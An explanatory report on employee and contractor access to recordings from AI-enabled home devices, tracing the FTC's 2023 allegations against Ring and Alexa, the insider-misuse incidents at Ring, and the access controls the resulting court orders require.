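# Employee access to recordings from AI-enabled consumer devices, and the controls against misuse

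## How recordings from home devices reach company staff

Smart speakers, video doorbells, indoor cameras and camera glasses do much of their work on computers that the manufacturer runs. The device captures sound or pictures, sends them over the internet, and gets back an answer, an alert or a stored clip. The term *recording* covers any audio, video or image that a consumer device captures and the company holds, whether stored or live. Employees and outside contractors may be able to open these recordings. *Human review* means that one of them watches a recording, listens to it or reads its transcript, for any purpose.

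Companies have people review recordings for mostly mundane reasons. Judging whether a particular review is acceptable requires knowing how the company got the recording, who opened it and why.

### From the trigger to the server

The path is best documented for voice assistants. *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021), from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, splits a voice request into nine steps. The first few determine what leaves the home. On standby, the microphone runs all the time, but the sound goes only into a buffer a few seconds long. A small program on the device checks that sound for the wake word ("Alexa", "Hey Google"). If it finds a match, the device starts streaming sound to the company's servers, where a larger program often checks for the wake word again. Other software then turns the speech into text, works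 out what the person wants and sends back a reply.

The comparison on the device produces a confidence score, and the company chooses the cut-off for streaming. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, took control of a first-generation Amazon Echo and decrypted its traffic to see how this worked. The Echo started streaming when the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.57. The cut-off dropped to 0.43 while the speaker was playing music or in a call. Scores between 0.1 and the cut-off counted as near misses, and the Echo sent nothing.

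The audio that the Echo sent to Amazon began about half a second before the wake word. If Amazon's servers then rejected the match, they signaled the Echo to stop, but it had already sent one or two seconds of speech. If the servers also mistook the sound for the wake word, ten seconds or more could follow. On nearly every assistant the researchers tested, an indicator light came on whenever the device sent audio, but a Xiaomi speaker seemed to upload near misses with the light off.

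Those figures come from one old model with 2019 software, but Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* describes the same double check for current devices. However, fewer requests now need the wake word. When a customer joins Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant, Amazon switches on a mode that accepts follow-up requests without it. Google likewise keeps the microphone open briefly after some requests to Gemini for Home, its household assistant. Owners of three earlier Echo models could once stop Amazon from processing their commands on its servers, but according to WashU's *How Alexa is listening*, only a very small minority of English-speaking customers did so, and Amazon has since withdrawn the option.

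Ring, Amazon's doorbell and camera company, records video for subscribers when a device detects motion, a visitor presses the doorbell, or the owner opens the live view. It keeps the clips for up to 180 days.

### What the company holds afterwards

A single recording soon becomes several records. Amazon makes a text transcript of each spoken request. Ring makes a second copy of a video when the customer creates a link to share it. Google generates written descriptions of camera events for subscribers on its top plan, and its *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* gives the example "dog barking and digging in garden". Someone who can read that description can learn a fair amount about the clip without opening it.

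Deleting a recording does not always remove every copy. Amazon tells customers that deletion can take some time, that it may leave copies no longer linked to an account, and that the company may keep systems already trained on the data. The *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023) alleges that, until mid-2019, Amazon deleted voice recordings on request but kept the transcripts in other data stores, where they remained available for product improvement. The US government brought the complaint on a referral from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency.

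A criminal investigation in February 2026 showed that footage from a home camera can be recoverable even when the owner has no paid subscription. Nancy Guthrie had disappeared from her home in Arizona, and the sheriff said there was no footage from her Google Nest doorbell because she had no subscription. Days later the FBI released footage, which its director said had come from "residual data located in backend systems". Jim Jones, who directs the digital forensics programme at George Mason University, said in Michigan Public's *How the FBI might have gotten inaccessible camera footage* (2026) that a camera without a subscription probably still uploads its data. He said the company has no obligation to keep that data, but it stays recoverable until new data overwrites it.

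A review of a company's controls should begin with a list of every place where copies of recordings are stored. Strict limits on access to the main video store do not protect copies in a transcript database, a backup or a folder of training clips. The customer's app cannot show whether other copies exist, because it displays only what the customer can still see.

### Why someone opens a recording

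Staff open recordings for four ordinary reasons, and each calls for a different view of the data.

The first is *annotation*, in which people label what a recording contains so that the company can train or test an AI model on it. In the EDPB's example, a user has to repeat a command three times. The company sends the three attempts and their transcripts to reviewers, who correct the text, and the corrected set is added to the training data. A reviewer needs the clip, the software's output and perhaps the exchange just before it, but not the customer's name, address or the rest of their history. Removing those details protects the customer only partly because, as the EDPB points out, both the voice and the words can identify a speaker.

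A customer support agent has to know who the customer is, but needs only the recordings that bear on the complaint, and only while the case is open. *Just-in-time access* suits this work well because the company grants access for one stated task and the system withdraws it automatically after a set time. Ring now says that its support staff can see only the videos a customer chooses to share with them.

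Engineers sometimes need recordings to diagnose a fault. If a camera's picture turns purple at night, they need some night footage from that model, but it doesn't matter whose garden it shows. Often, crash reports and performance logs are enough. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), filed against Ring, similarly argues that an engineer working on a floodlight camera might need some video from outdoor devices, but that this does not justify access to video from customers' bedrooms. Fault-finding is also easy to overlook in a privacy policy, because a promise not to train models on customers' data doesn't rule it out. Google, for example, says that it does not train its models on unidentified guests' requests, but it temporarily stores transcripts of them to deal with technical problems.

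Staff also access recordings to answer legal and safety requests, either when police have a warrant or when someone's life is in danger and the company decides to disclose without one. Staff handling a request need to know which account and period it covers. They may also need help from a colleague with unusually deep access. In the Guthrie case, Google itself recovered the doorbell data, according to Fortune (2026). Few people should hold such access, and a company should be able to account for every use of it. The basic tool for this is an *access log*, which records who opened which recording, when, and for what stated reason.

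All four reasons apply only if the company can read the file. With *end-to-end encryption*, only the customer's devices hold the keys, so the company cannot view the recording. This also disables features that process video on the company's servers.

### Why AI features add to human review

Automation lets a device answer routine requests, such as questions about the weather, without an employee listening. But developers need a steady supply of human judgements to build and correct that automation.

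Much of this training is supervised, meaning that a model learns from examples that people have labeled with the right answer. Amazon gives the example of a customer who asks for the weather in Austin and gets a reply about Boston. A person listening to the request can tell which city the customer named, and the corrected example helps the model with the next customer who has a similar accent or a similarly noisy kitchen. The FTC observed in 2023 that AI developers often rely on human reviewers for this labeling. The EDPB went further and wrote that training such systems necessarily requires human intervention.

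Errors are a second reason companies need people to listen to recordings. The clearest example is the false wake-up, where the software mistakes another sound for its wake word. If a false wake-up scores above the cut-off and passes both checks, the system treats it as a real request, and the mistake goes unnoticed until the customer complains or a person listens and notices that nobody said "Alexa". Arkansas Online (2019) reported that the French *avec sa* ("with his" or "with her") could set off the Alexa wake word and the Spanish *hecho* could pass for "Echo", and that Amazon had recruited people to catch what its algorithms missed. Schönherr and colleagues played ordinary material such as television programmes and news to 11 speakers from eight manufacturers and found hundreds of such triggers. Companies are still working on the problem, and Android Authority lists fewer accidental activations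 among the improvements in an update to Gemini for Home.

A company that wants to fix errors will pick out recordings where something seems to have gone wrong, and those will include a larger share of moments that nobody meant to record. The recordings that reviewers receive can therefore be more intimate than a random sample of customers' requests.

Generative AI also gives reviewers more to check. Reviewers of an older assistant mostly checked whether the transcript was right. Amazon now describes people judging whether an answer about a current event was accurate, appropriate and properly personalised. Google tells Gemini for Home users that human reviewers may read and annotate their interactions, but it does not share video, audio or identifying details with reviewers unless the customer separately agrees.

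Amazon says that people review an "extremely small sample" of interactions but gives no figure. Even a small sample could include many recordings. Amazon had sold well over 100 million Echo devices by 2023, according to the government's complaint. As a hypothetical example, if each device handled one request a day and staff reviewed one request in 100,000, they would hear more than 1,000 requests a day.

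AI features do not necessarily require staff to review the recordings of customers who never agreed to it. Models need labelled examples, but these can come from people who have consented. Ring says its research staff now view only videos that are already public or that users, employees and their friends and family have given explicit permission to use. A company may find such a collection smaller or less varied than it would like, but this drawback does not show that it has no alternative to using recordings without consent.

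### Three problems under one headline

A headline such as "Employees watched customers' videos" can describe three quite different failures.

In the first type of case, the company authorised the review but never clearly told the customer. Suppose a woman asks her speaker how long to boil an egg while she argues with her son, and a contractor transcribes the clip, following every rule. The customer had agreed to terms that mentioned, some way down, using data "to improve our services". The staff did nothing wrong, but the company failed to inform her clearly, and tighter security would not fix that. A fair amount of what the press calls spying is of this type. For example, UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses* describes contractors at a site with strict rules against recording devices, doing assigned work on images that some owners had captured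 by accident. The remedy is *affirmative express consent*, which means specific, informed agreement given after a clear disclosure that is separate from the terms of service.

The second problem is *overbroad access*, meaning permission to open recordings that a person's job does not require, even if that person never uses it. Suppose a billing analyst's login will open any nursery camera in the country, but she has never tried it and does not know it would work. The company still has a serious weakness, because the next person in her job may be more curious, or a thief may steal her password. The government alleged that at Amazon, between August 2018 and September 2019, about 30,000 employees could access Alexa users' voice recordings and roughly half of them had no business need to. The allegation does not depend on whether any of them listened. Overbroad access violates *least privilege*,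 the rule that each person gets only the access the job requires. Because people change jobs and keep their old permissions, companies also need an *access review*, a periodic check that everyone who holds a permission still needs it.

*Insider misuse* occurs when an employee or contractor uses their access for a purpose the company did not authorise. Suppose a support agent whose job is to open customers' doorbell clips every day looks up his former girlfriend's address and watches who comes to her door. He may have had exactly the access his work required. Narrow permissions would have reduced the number of people he could spy on, perhaps to none if the system had required an open support case, but the company cannot use permissions alone to distinguish good reasons for access from bad ones. To catch him, it also needs an access log and someone to review it.

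Undisclosed review, overbroad access and misuse can occur together, and the FTC alleged all three at Ring. Overbroad access makes misuse easier, and customers who do not know that review happens are unlikely to ask who is doing it. The three still need to be assessed separately, because a company can disclose its review practices clearly while letting every engineer view every video, or restrict access tightly without telling customers that contractors label the clips.

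US and European law address these failures differently. In the United States, according to the FTC's Alexa complaint, a practice is deceptive if it misrepresents or misleadingly omits a material fact. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to keep personal data secure. For voice assistants, the EDPB says this means protecting the data's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

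American cases often end in a *consent order*, a settlement that a court or agency enters and that imposes binding duties on the company. The company usually does not admit the allegations. One common duty is to undergo an *independent assessment*, a periodic outside examination of the company's privacy and security programme.

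## What happened at Ring, 2016 to 2020

The fullest public account of staff misusing recordings from home devices is the complaint the FTC filed against Ring in May 2023. It describes five incidents between 2017 and 2019, and the changes Ring made to staff access over the same years. These remain allegations, because Ring settled on the day of filing and no court weighed the evidence. The FTC files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company is breaking the law or is about to. Ring disputes the allegations and denies breaking the law, though it has confirmed that it dismissed staff who sought access to video beyond what their jobs required. The FTC also alleged that outsiders with stolen or guessed passwords broke into about 55,000 US customers' accounts, a separate problem from staff access.

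### How the whole company came to have access

In 2016 Ring opened an office in Kyiv, where engineers cost a fraction of what they did in the United States, to develop software that would let its doorbells tell a visitor from a passing car. The Information, which interviewed 24 current and former employees for a December 2018 investigation, traced the Kyiv team's access to customers' video to a meeting there two years earlier. Jamie Siminoff, Ring's founder and chief executive, asked the team of about 30 how he could make their jobs easier, and an engineer replied that they needed customers' video. Siminoff agreed on the spot, according to people who attended the meeting or heard about it, and the Kyiv staff soon had a database of customers' video history.

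Jason Mitura, an engineer who had helped set up the office, told colleagues he was worried. Most of the team were inexperienced and had no training in handling such material. Siminoff told The Information that he did not recall the meeting and had left the decision to senior managers.

The engineers needed footage, but it did not have to come from customers. Google's Nest, Ring's main competitor, told The Information that it trained its equivalent software in its own lab and with cameras in employees' homes.

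A source told The Intercept (2019) that staff in Kyiv had access to a cloud folder holding every video from every Ring camera in the world, with a database that matched each file to a customer. The source also said that executives and engineers in the United States could use the technical support portal to watch live feeds from some customers' cameras with only the customer's email address. The source had not personally seen any egregious abuse. Another source said that workers who labeled video for training also worked on footage from inside homes and sometimes showed each other clips.

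The FTC alleges that before September 2017 every Ring employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, could open every customer's videos regardless of their job, and that before July 2017 nothing restricted them from downloading, saving or sharing the files. It also alleges that Ring did not encrypt stored video until August 2019, so anyone who obtained a file could play it. Many of the files came from bedrooms, nurseries and bathrooms, where customers routinely put Ring's indoor cameras. Ring has sold more than a million of these cameras since 2016.

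Ring's employee handbook prohibited misuse of company data, and staff signed an agreement to the same effect. But according to the FTC, Ring gave no privacy or security training before May 2018 and never otherwise told staff that customers' video was sensitive.

Two former members of Ring's Kyiv operation disputed the reports about Ukraine in AIN.UA's *What is Ring and what happened?* (2019). Kostiantyn Bokhan, Ring's research director in Kyiv for part of 2017, said that annotators saw only videos that customers had chosen to share, which Ring copied to a separate folder. A developer who worked there until August 2018 said that annotators could not download anything and did not know whose video they were watching. AIN.UA could not establish whether Ring had followed these procedures from the start.

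The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to. Both men described the tool that annotators used, while The Information described administrative access to the web interface where Ring kept customers' videos. A company can limit people to an approved list in one program and give them full access in another. But Bokhan's claim that the team used only shared videos in 2017 conflicts with the FTC's statement that Ring did not adopt that limit until early 2018.

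### The summer of 2017

The FTC alleges that between June and August 2017, a male employee watched thousands of recordings from the indoor cameras of at least 81 women, some of them customers and some his colleagues at Ring. He looked for cameras that their owners had given names such as "Master Bedroom", "Master Bathroom" and "Spy Cam". He did this on hundreds of occasions, often for an hour or more a day.

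Ring's systems did not flag any of it. In August a female colleague discovered what he was doing and told her supervisor, who at first dismissed the report, saying it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor escalated the report only after noticing that everyone the man watched was one of the "pretty girls". Ring then reviewed part of his activity and fired him.

The supervisor's first answer may well have been sincere. Ring's engineers could open anything, so one who opened many accounts appeared to be doing his job. The engineer's misuse was visible only to someone who looked at which accounts he had chosen. Ring could reconstruct some of his activity afterwards, which suggests that some record of it existed and that nobody had been checking.

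In September 2017 Ring responded by requiring customer service agents to get a customer's consent before opening that customer's videos. Until then, an agent helping one caller could also browse the videos of thousands of people who had never called. But the new rule would not have stopped the man, because it did not apply to engineers, and the supervisor's remark implies that he was one. Hundreds of employees and Ukrainian contractors kept access to all video, whether or not they needed it.

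### Narrower permissions and further incidents in 2018

The next known case came four months later, in January 2018. According to the FTC, a male employee used a female co-worker's email address to find her camera, then watched her stored recordings without her permission. The Intercept's source described the same weakness a year later, saying that anyone with high-level access could use a person's email address to find that person's cameras.

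Ring then made two larger changes. It limited research and development to videos that customers had posted publicly and videos from employees, contractors, and their friends and family who had agreed in writing. It also required engineers, including those in Ukraine, to have a business need before opening a customer's video. The FTC dates both changes to February 2018 in one part of its complaint and to January 2018 in others. It says Ring was improving its security to appeal to potential buyers. Amazon's purchase of Ring became public in February 2018.

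The research limit dealt with human review that customers had not knowingly accepted. The FTC alleges that until December 2017, Ring's terms mentioned using recordings for product improvement but did not tell customers that staff could watch all of the recordings. For a few weeks afterward, Ring relied on a dense passage in its privacy policy and a box that customers had to tick. The written consent forms of early 2018 described the review clearly, but people who posted clips on Neighbors, Ring's app for sharing footage with others nearby, did not get one. A customer could post a video of a parcel thief to warn neighbors without learning that someone in Kyiv might draw boxes around the people in it. The Intercept found in January 2019 that neither Ring's terms nor its privacy policy mentioned people labeling video.

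Under the business-need rule, engineers could no longer browse customers' video simply because their login allowed it, but the rule did not cover people who bypassed the permission system. In February 2018 a contractor in Ukraine built an unauthorised "tunnel" into Ring's services to try to reach customers' video. The FTC does not allege that the contractor succeeded. Ring's systems again failed to detect the misconduct, which an employee again happened to report. Ring then removed the Ukrainian team's ability to create such connections.

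In May 2018, an employee gave information about a customer's recordings to the customer's ex-husband without the customer's consent. The FTC gives no further detail. Unlike in the earlier incidents, the harm came from disclosing the information to someone else, and the employee could have had a legitimate reason to open the recordings.

That same month, Amazon representatives visited the Kyiv office. Former employees told The Information that Amazon afterwards required staff to use a digital key that worked only inside the building. Staff found this inconvenient and soon had a workaround that let them log in from any computer, including at home. When one former employee wrote to a colleague in the United States about trouble with his account, his team leader scolded him and said the Kyiv office could restore his access without help from headquarters, by giving him what amounted to administrative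 privileges.

The Information also reported that in October 2018, low-level employees could still open user information and video that customers had shared. The February rules probably allowed access to the shared video, but it is less clear why people labeling clips needed user information.

In February 2019 Ring extended the consent rule so that most employees and contractors could open a customer's private video only if that customer agreed. This change was the first to cover the kind of access behind the 2017 and January 2018 incidents. An unspecified group remained exempt. According to Ring, by January 2020 that group consisted of three employees who maintained its cloud storage.

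The last incident on the FTC's list began before that change and continued after it. In August 2020, a whistleblower told Ring that a former employee had given Ring devices to many people between March 2018 and September 2019 and then accessed their videos without their knowledge. The whistleblower also said the employee took copies of the videos when he left the company. This is the least certain of the five cases because the FTC is relaying the whistleblower's allegations.

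The FTC does not explain how the man opened the recordings, and the right controls depend on the answer. If he used his staff access, then for seven months the consent rule of February 2019 either failed or did not apply to him. If he set up the cameras himself and kept a login to the accounts, he got in as a customer would, and limits on staff permissions would not have stopped him.

### How the incidents came to light

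According to the FTC, Ring learned of these incidents only because people reported them. The complaint specifically mentions the colleague in 2017, the employee who reported the tunnel and the whistleblower in 2020. For the January and May 2018 incidents, it includes only a general statement that employees reported them. Ring gave staff no security training before May 2018, and the FTC says the company had never made them responsible for reporting misuse.

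Reports of this kind depend on someone noticing the misuse, and a colleague is much less likely to notice what someone watches alone at home than what is on the next desk's screen. Reports can also come late. Ring heard about the 2017 viewing within about three months of its start, but the whistleblower's report arrived almost two and a half years after the alleged conduct began and 11 months after the man had left.

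The FTC concludes that Ring "has no idea" how many times staff misused their access, because it lacked basic measures to monitor access and detect misuse. The agency reasonably infers that it is "highly likely" many other incidents went undetected. Five cases surfaced by luck, so they set a minimum but give no basis for estimating the total. Better monitoring later could not fill this gap, because Ring could not recreate logs it had not kept at the time.

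The complaint is inconsistent about when the gap in monitoring ended, giving February 2019 in paragraph 24 and January 2018 in paragraph 48, which lists Ring's failures. The tunnel and the disclosure to the ex-husband both fall in the 13 months between those dates. Ring therefore either missed the tunnel despite having some monitoring, if the earlier date is right, or had little or nothing in place to catch it. The whistleblower's case continued past both dates, so if that allegation is true, Ring missed at least one case after it began monitoring.

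### Ring's response

In December 2018 The Information reported that current and former Ring executives were not aware of employees ever using customers' videos inappropriately. According to the FTC, Ring had by then dealt with four incidents and dismissed at least one man. In January 2019 a Ring spokesperson told The Intercept that the company had never given employees access to live streams, but several of the publication's sources contradicted this. The FTC later alleged that hundreds of employees and contractors had been able to watch live streams.

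The most detailed reply is a January 2020 letter from Brian Huseman, Amazon's vice president of public policy, to five US senators who had asked about Ring's practices. Ring (2020) acknowledged four complaints or inquiries in four years about a team member's access to video. Each person was authorised to view video but tried to access more than the job required, and Ring dismissed each of them after investigating. Fortune (2020) noted that Huseman did not specify what customer data was involved. Vice obtained the letter and asked about the dismissals, but a spokesperson replied that Ring does not comment on personnel matters.

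The FTC also describes four incidents that Ring knew of by that date. They may be the same four, but Huseman gave no dates, so nobody can be sure. The whistleblower's case cannot be among them, because Ring did not learn of it until seven months after the letter, although the alleged conduct had ended four months before it. The letter's figure was a count of complaints received, but a reader could easily have taken it for a count of incidents.

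Huseman also described the controls then in force. The 2018 limit on research footage still applied. Support staff could watch a live feed only if the customer granted temporary access to solve a problem. Ring periodically reviewed who had access, and Amazon's internal audit team had done two audits in 2019, whose results were confidential.

Huseman wrote that "Ring logs and monitors all access", but he gave little detail to support this. When the senators asked how Ring controlled, logged and audited access to video, he mostly described conduct policies. The only log he described in that answer covered the customer service interface, which staff used for account information and device settings. He did not explain who examined the logs or what would prompt them to act.

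When the FTC case became public, Ring (2023) responded that the agency had mischaracterised Ring's security practices and was drawing on matters that the company had "promptly addressed on its own", well before the inquiry began. The FTC's chronology partly supports this, since the main access changes date from 2017 to 2019. "Promptly" is harder to accept, because Ring took about five months after the first incident to restrict engineers' access at all, and another employee spied on a colleague in the meantime. Ring's reply did not discuss the individual incidents.

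Ring now tells customers that its employees cannot view or control live streams, and that policies and controls restrict their access to stored video. It is also adding a technical barrier. Ring's *Throw Away the Key Encryption* (2026) describes a system, TAKE, in which Ring holds a copy of the keys to a customer's videos for 24 hours and then permanently deletes that copy. During those hours, Ring's software can use the keys to run features such as video search. Ring says its operators cannot access the protected store that holds the keys, and that it logs every release of a key from that store.

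Amazon planned to introduce TAKE in phases from September 2026 and to make it the default for everyone only once the rollout is complete. Until they get it, customers depend on the older policies and permissions. Fight for the Future's *Ring = ICE*, a campaign page that urges people to turn off their Ring cameras at Halloween, nevertheless says TAKE significantly limits the chance that employees will see footage. *Cold TAKE* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that TAKE still does not deliver real privacy. TAKE does not protect clips that customers post on Neighbors or donate to Ring, and Ring's research team still uses both.

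## What regulators found and what they now require

In one of its three charges against Ring, the FTC treated staff access that customers did not know about as unlawful, whether or not anyone abused it, so the case matters to other companies too. The court order that settled the case sets out in detail how Ring must control such access. In a case over Alexa filed the same day, the government also alleged that far too many employees could open recordings, but that settlement put almost no controls on who can hear them.

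### When access itself is unfair

Under Section 5 of the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In Count II of the Ring complaint, the FTC applied this test only to Ring's practice of letting thousands of employees and contractors open recordings of customers' intimate spaces without the customers' knowledge or consent.

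The FTC made two arguments about injury. It argued that giving so many people access put customers at risk of exposure, and that the law covers practices that are likely to cause harm, even if none has occurred yet. It also alleged that the viewing itself did harm, even when the viewer had a business purpose, because it intruded on people's homes and showed strangers their children, their visitors and people partly undressed.

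This is probably the easiest part of the case to dispute. A customer who never learns that someone in Kyiv drew a box around her in a recording has lost no money and feels no distress. The FTC argued that the intrusion itself was the injury. It also argued that customers had paid for a private, secure camera and received something worse, but it tied that financial loss to Ring's failure to keep unauthorised people out.

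The other two conditions were easier to meet. Customers could not have avoided the harm because they had no way of knowing what happened inside Ring. On benefits, the FTC said Ring could have prevented or reduced the harm with readily available, fairly cheap measures, though it did not claim that watching customers' video was useless to Ring. It suggested comparing Ring's practice with having a few well-trained employees do the product work while someone monitored whether they followed the rules. Ring's own history supports the FTC's argument, because Ring has continued to develop new features since early 2018 while limiting its research to public videos and videos from people who agreed.

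The other two counts rest on different facts. Count I alleges deception, based on Ring's advertising of its indoor camera with slogans such as "Small in size. Big on peace of mind". The FTC argued that customers would take a promise of home security to include digital security, since a camera that a hacker can switch off does not keep a home secure. Count III alleges that Ring unfairly failed to provide reasonable security against unauthorised access. Much of the evidence concerns outsiders with stolen passwords, though the wording could also cover an employee who exceeds his authority.

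Count II, which treats undisclosed access as unfair, covers an annotator who opens a customer's bedroom video because a manager assigned it. The other two counts do not clearly cover him. He is authorised, so there is no break-in, and a company that makes no promises about security might avoid a deception charge. The FTC blurred this distinction when it announced that Ring "deceived its customers by failing to restrict" staff access. In the complaint, the deception count concerns Ring's security claims.

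A company with excellent security and truthful advertising could therefore still face a charge like Count II. Ring's old terms of service, which mentioned using recordings for product improvement, did not protect it. The law firm WilmerHale's *FTC Announces Enforcement Actions Against Amazon's Alexa and Ring Divisions* advised companies to stop relying on that phrase as a catch-all and to tell customers who will use their data. Because the count refers to access without "knowledge or consent", it is unclear whether a company would satisfy the FTC if it clearly told customers about review but never asked for their agreement.

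### What the Ring order requires

A federal judge signed the FTC's settlement with Ring, the *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023), on 16 June 2023. It required Ring to pay $5.8 million, delete certain recordings and the models built from them, and set up a privacy and security programme within 180 days and maintain it for 20 years.

Ring had to delete only those recordings that it collected before March 2018 and that staff had both reviewed and annotated for research and development. Recordings that an employee watched for his own gratification were not covered unless someone had also annotated them. Ring also had to delete any face embeddings, which are sets of numbers computed from an image of a face, that it collected before March 2018. It had to destroy any model or algorithm developed even partly from the annotated recordings. If that was technically infeasible,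 Ring's chief executive had to identify the model and explain why in a sworn statement to the FTC.

Ring must also have a policy that prohibits human review of a customer's recording except on one of five grounds:

- a law or legal process, such as a search warrant, requires the review;
- the review is connected with an investigation of suspected or actual illegal activity;
- Ring needs it to establish, exercise or defend its legal rights;
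- it is "necessary or appropriate" to prevent physical or other harm, or financial loss;
- the account holder, or someone the account holder has authorised to use the account, has given affirmative express consent.

Only the last ground requires the customer's agreement. The investigation ground does not specify how serious the suspected offence must be or who must be investigating it. The harm ground is even broader, because "appropriate" is a weak standard and the financial loss could be Ring's own. Ring does not have to tell the customer about a review on any of these four grounds. A company that copied the list into its own policy without narrowing it would leave much to the judgement of whoever approves a review.

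Still, Ring now generally needs consent for the most common kinds of review, such as training an AI model, helping a customer or tracking down an ordinary fault, because they do not fit any of the four grounds for review without consent. A checkbox accepting the terms of service, like the one Ring used in December 2017, does not count as consent. Only account users can give consent, so a babysitter or visiting child who appears in the video has no say.

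Before anyone reviews a recording, Ring must train them and have them attest that they will open it only for the purpose Ring has specified. At least once a year, Ring must verify that it is restricting review as the order requires. An attestation will not stop someone determined to spy on people, but it makes it harder for them to claim later that they misunderstood the rules.

The order adds technical and administrative controls, with an exemption for staff who can open only encrypted files and cannot decrypt them.

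| Control | Ring's minimum duty | Does the exemption apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Security training | Train everyone whose job includes access to covered information, every 12 months | Yes |
| Network limits | Accept connections only from approved internet addresses, or use an equally strong protection | Yes |
| Staff login | Require multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code, or an equivalent approved in writing | Yes |
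| Job-based access | Limit each person to the recordings the job requires | Yes |
| Access review | Check every 12 months that each person still needs access | Yes |
| Logging | Log and monitor staff access, including every time someone opens a recording | Yes |
| Encryption | Encrypt all recordings in transit and in storage | No |
| Testing | Hire or assign people to try to break through the access controls every 12 months | No |

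Several of these requirements address problems described in the complaint or the press. For example, limiting connections to approved addresses would have obstructed the Kyiv staff who found a way to log in from home. Logging each time someone opens a recording would have left a full record of what was viewed by the engineer who watched 81 women in 2017. But the order does not require staff to state a reason each time they open a recording, or specify who must read the logs or what should raise an alarm.

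The encryption exemption makes sense in principle. A technician who moves encrypted files between servers but has no key cannot watch them, so logging his access would protect nobody. The exemption also gives Ring a reason to put recordings beyond its staff's reach. But it applies only to those "without the ability to decrypt", so an engineer who cannot read the files on one system but can fetch the key from another does not qualify. Ordinary encryption in storage will not exempt most staff either, because the systems they use decrypt the video before showing it to them.

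The order's definition of a recording has two exclusions that matter to anyone using the order as a model. The first is video that a customer has posted publicly or made available to anyone other than Ring. On that wording, the limits on review no longer cover a clip once a customer has sent it to a neighbour. The second is recordings that customers have submitted to Ring, with affirmative express consent, for customer service, marketing or research. The order does not require Ring to log who opens these recordings, though Ring may well do so.

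The definition also appears to exclude written descriptions that AI features generate from a clip, because it covers audio, video and photographic data. An employee could therefore learn something private by reading a description such as "woman in towel leaves bathroom" without opening a covered recording.

The reporting rule has a gap that matters more for insider misuse. Ring must report an incident to the FTC if it discovers that someone accessed recordings from ten or more accounts without authorisation, or if another law requires it to notify a government body. Ring would have to report the 2017 case, but probably not the cases of the employee who spied on one colleague in January 2018 or the one who gave a customer's information to her ex-husband. Stalking usually has one victim, so a ten-account threshold suits data breaches better than stalking.

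Ring also had to email everyone who had an account before 1 February 2018. The prescribed notice told them that, according to the FTC, a "limited number of employees" had viewed videos without permission several years earlier. Every recipient got the same text, and the order does not require Ring to tell any of the women in the 2017 case that someone had watched them. Ring did not have to notify customers who joined later, although three of the five alleged incidents happened or began after that date.

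Finally, for 20 years Ring must not misrepresent how much its staff and contractors access customers' recordings, or for what purposes. If Ring's current statement that employees cannot view live streams were false, the company would therefore be violating a court order. Independent assessors must examine the programme after the first year and every two years after that.

### Why the Alexa settlement did less about staff access

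The Alexa allegation was larger, at least in numbers. The FTC alleged that 30,000 Amazon employees had access to voice recordings and that about 15,000 of them had no business need for it. According to the complaint, many did not work on products that used Alexa, and the access violated Amazon's own written "least permission" policy.

Yet none of the complaint's four counts rests on that access. Two allege that Amazon deceived customers about deleting location data and voice recordings. A third alleges violations of the federal children's online privacy rule (COPPA). The fourth alleges that four practices were unfair: keeping children's recordings too long, storing location data where customers' deletion requests did not reach it, failing to honour deletion requests, and failing to tell customers that their requests had not been honoured. Employee access appears only in the discussion of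 injury, where the government says that unlawfully keeping data made further harm more likely, for example through unnecessary access by employees.

Official summaries have obscured what the complaint against Amazon charged. The FTC told businesses that the unfair practices related to "deletion, retention, and employee access to data". The court order describes the complaint as charging that Amazon misrepresented how it limited employees' access to voice information. The complaint mentions Amazon's assurances that it carefully limited access, but no count is based on them.

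The government did not explain why it treated the two companies differently. It did not allege that any Amazon employee had misused a recording, but Count II against Ring did not depend on misuse either. Video from bedrooms may have made a stronger case than voice recordings of everyday requests, such as asking for the weather. The Alexa complaint therefore gives little support to the view that excessive permissions are unlawful on their own.

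The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief*, which a judge signed in July 2023, requires a 20-year privacy programme with access controls, staff training and yearly access reviews. In line with the charges, these requirements apply to location data from the Alexa app but not to the voice recordings that the 30,000 employees could open.

The order permanently bars Amazon from misrepresenting how it retains, deletes or permits access to voice recordings. It covers audio and full transcripts, which the Ring order seems to miss. The Amazon order excludes recordings that Amazon does not store with other personal information and cannot reasonably link to it, so clips that Amazon had properly stripped of identifying details before sending them to annotators could fall outside the order. Amazon must also delete voice recordings when customers ask,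 and must not use them afterwards to create or improve a model. It may keep any model it had already built, whereas Ring had to destroy the models it had developed from annotated recordings.

Amazon paid $25 million over Alexa, more than four times what Ring paid, but the amounts are weak evidence of how seriously the government took staff access. Amazon's payment was a civil penalty that went to the US Treasury, while the FTC could use Ring's for refunds. The government had sought penalties in the Alexa case for violations of the children's privacy rule, and the Ring complaint included no claim under that rule.

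The Alexa complaint also shows why a company that believes it has fixed a deletion problem should test again later. Amazon found in February 2018 that it was keeping location data that customers had asked it to delete, and in October it recorded the problem as fixed. The following April it discovered that the fix had not worked. It took corrective action in September 2019 but kept finding more deletion errors until early 2022. In the meantime, employees regularly used data from those storage locations to improve Alexa.

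### What the settlements prove

Both companies settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Their representatives signed the agreements on 24 May 2023, a week before the government filed its complaints. The judges therefore approved terms the parties had already negotiated and never heard evidence about who watched or listened to what. ITPro's *Amazon's Ring agrees to $5.8m settlement over alleged use of its cameras* reported that the FTC "found" Ring had not given adequate notice or obtained consent, though "alleged" would have been more accurate.

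One clause in each order treats the facts alleged in the complaint as true, but only if the FTC later goes to court to collect the money, for instance in a bankruptcy case. A customer who sued Ring over the same events would still have to prove them.

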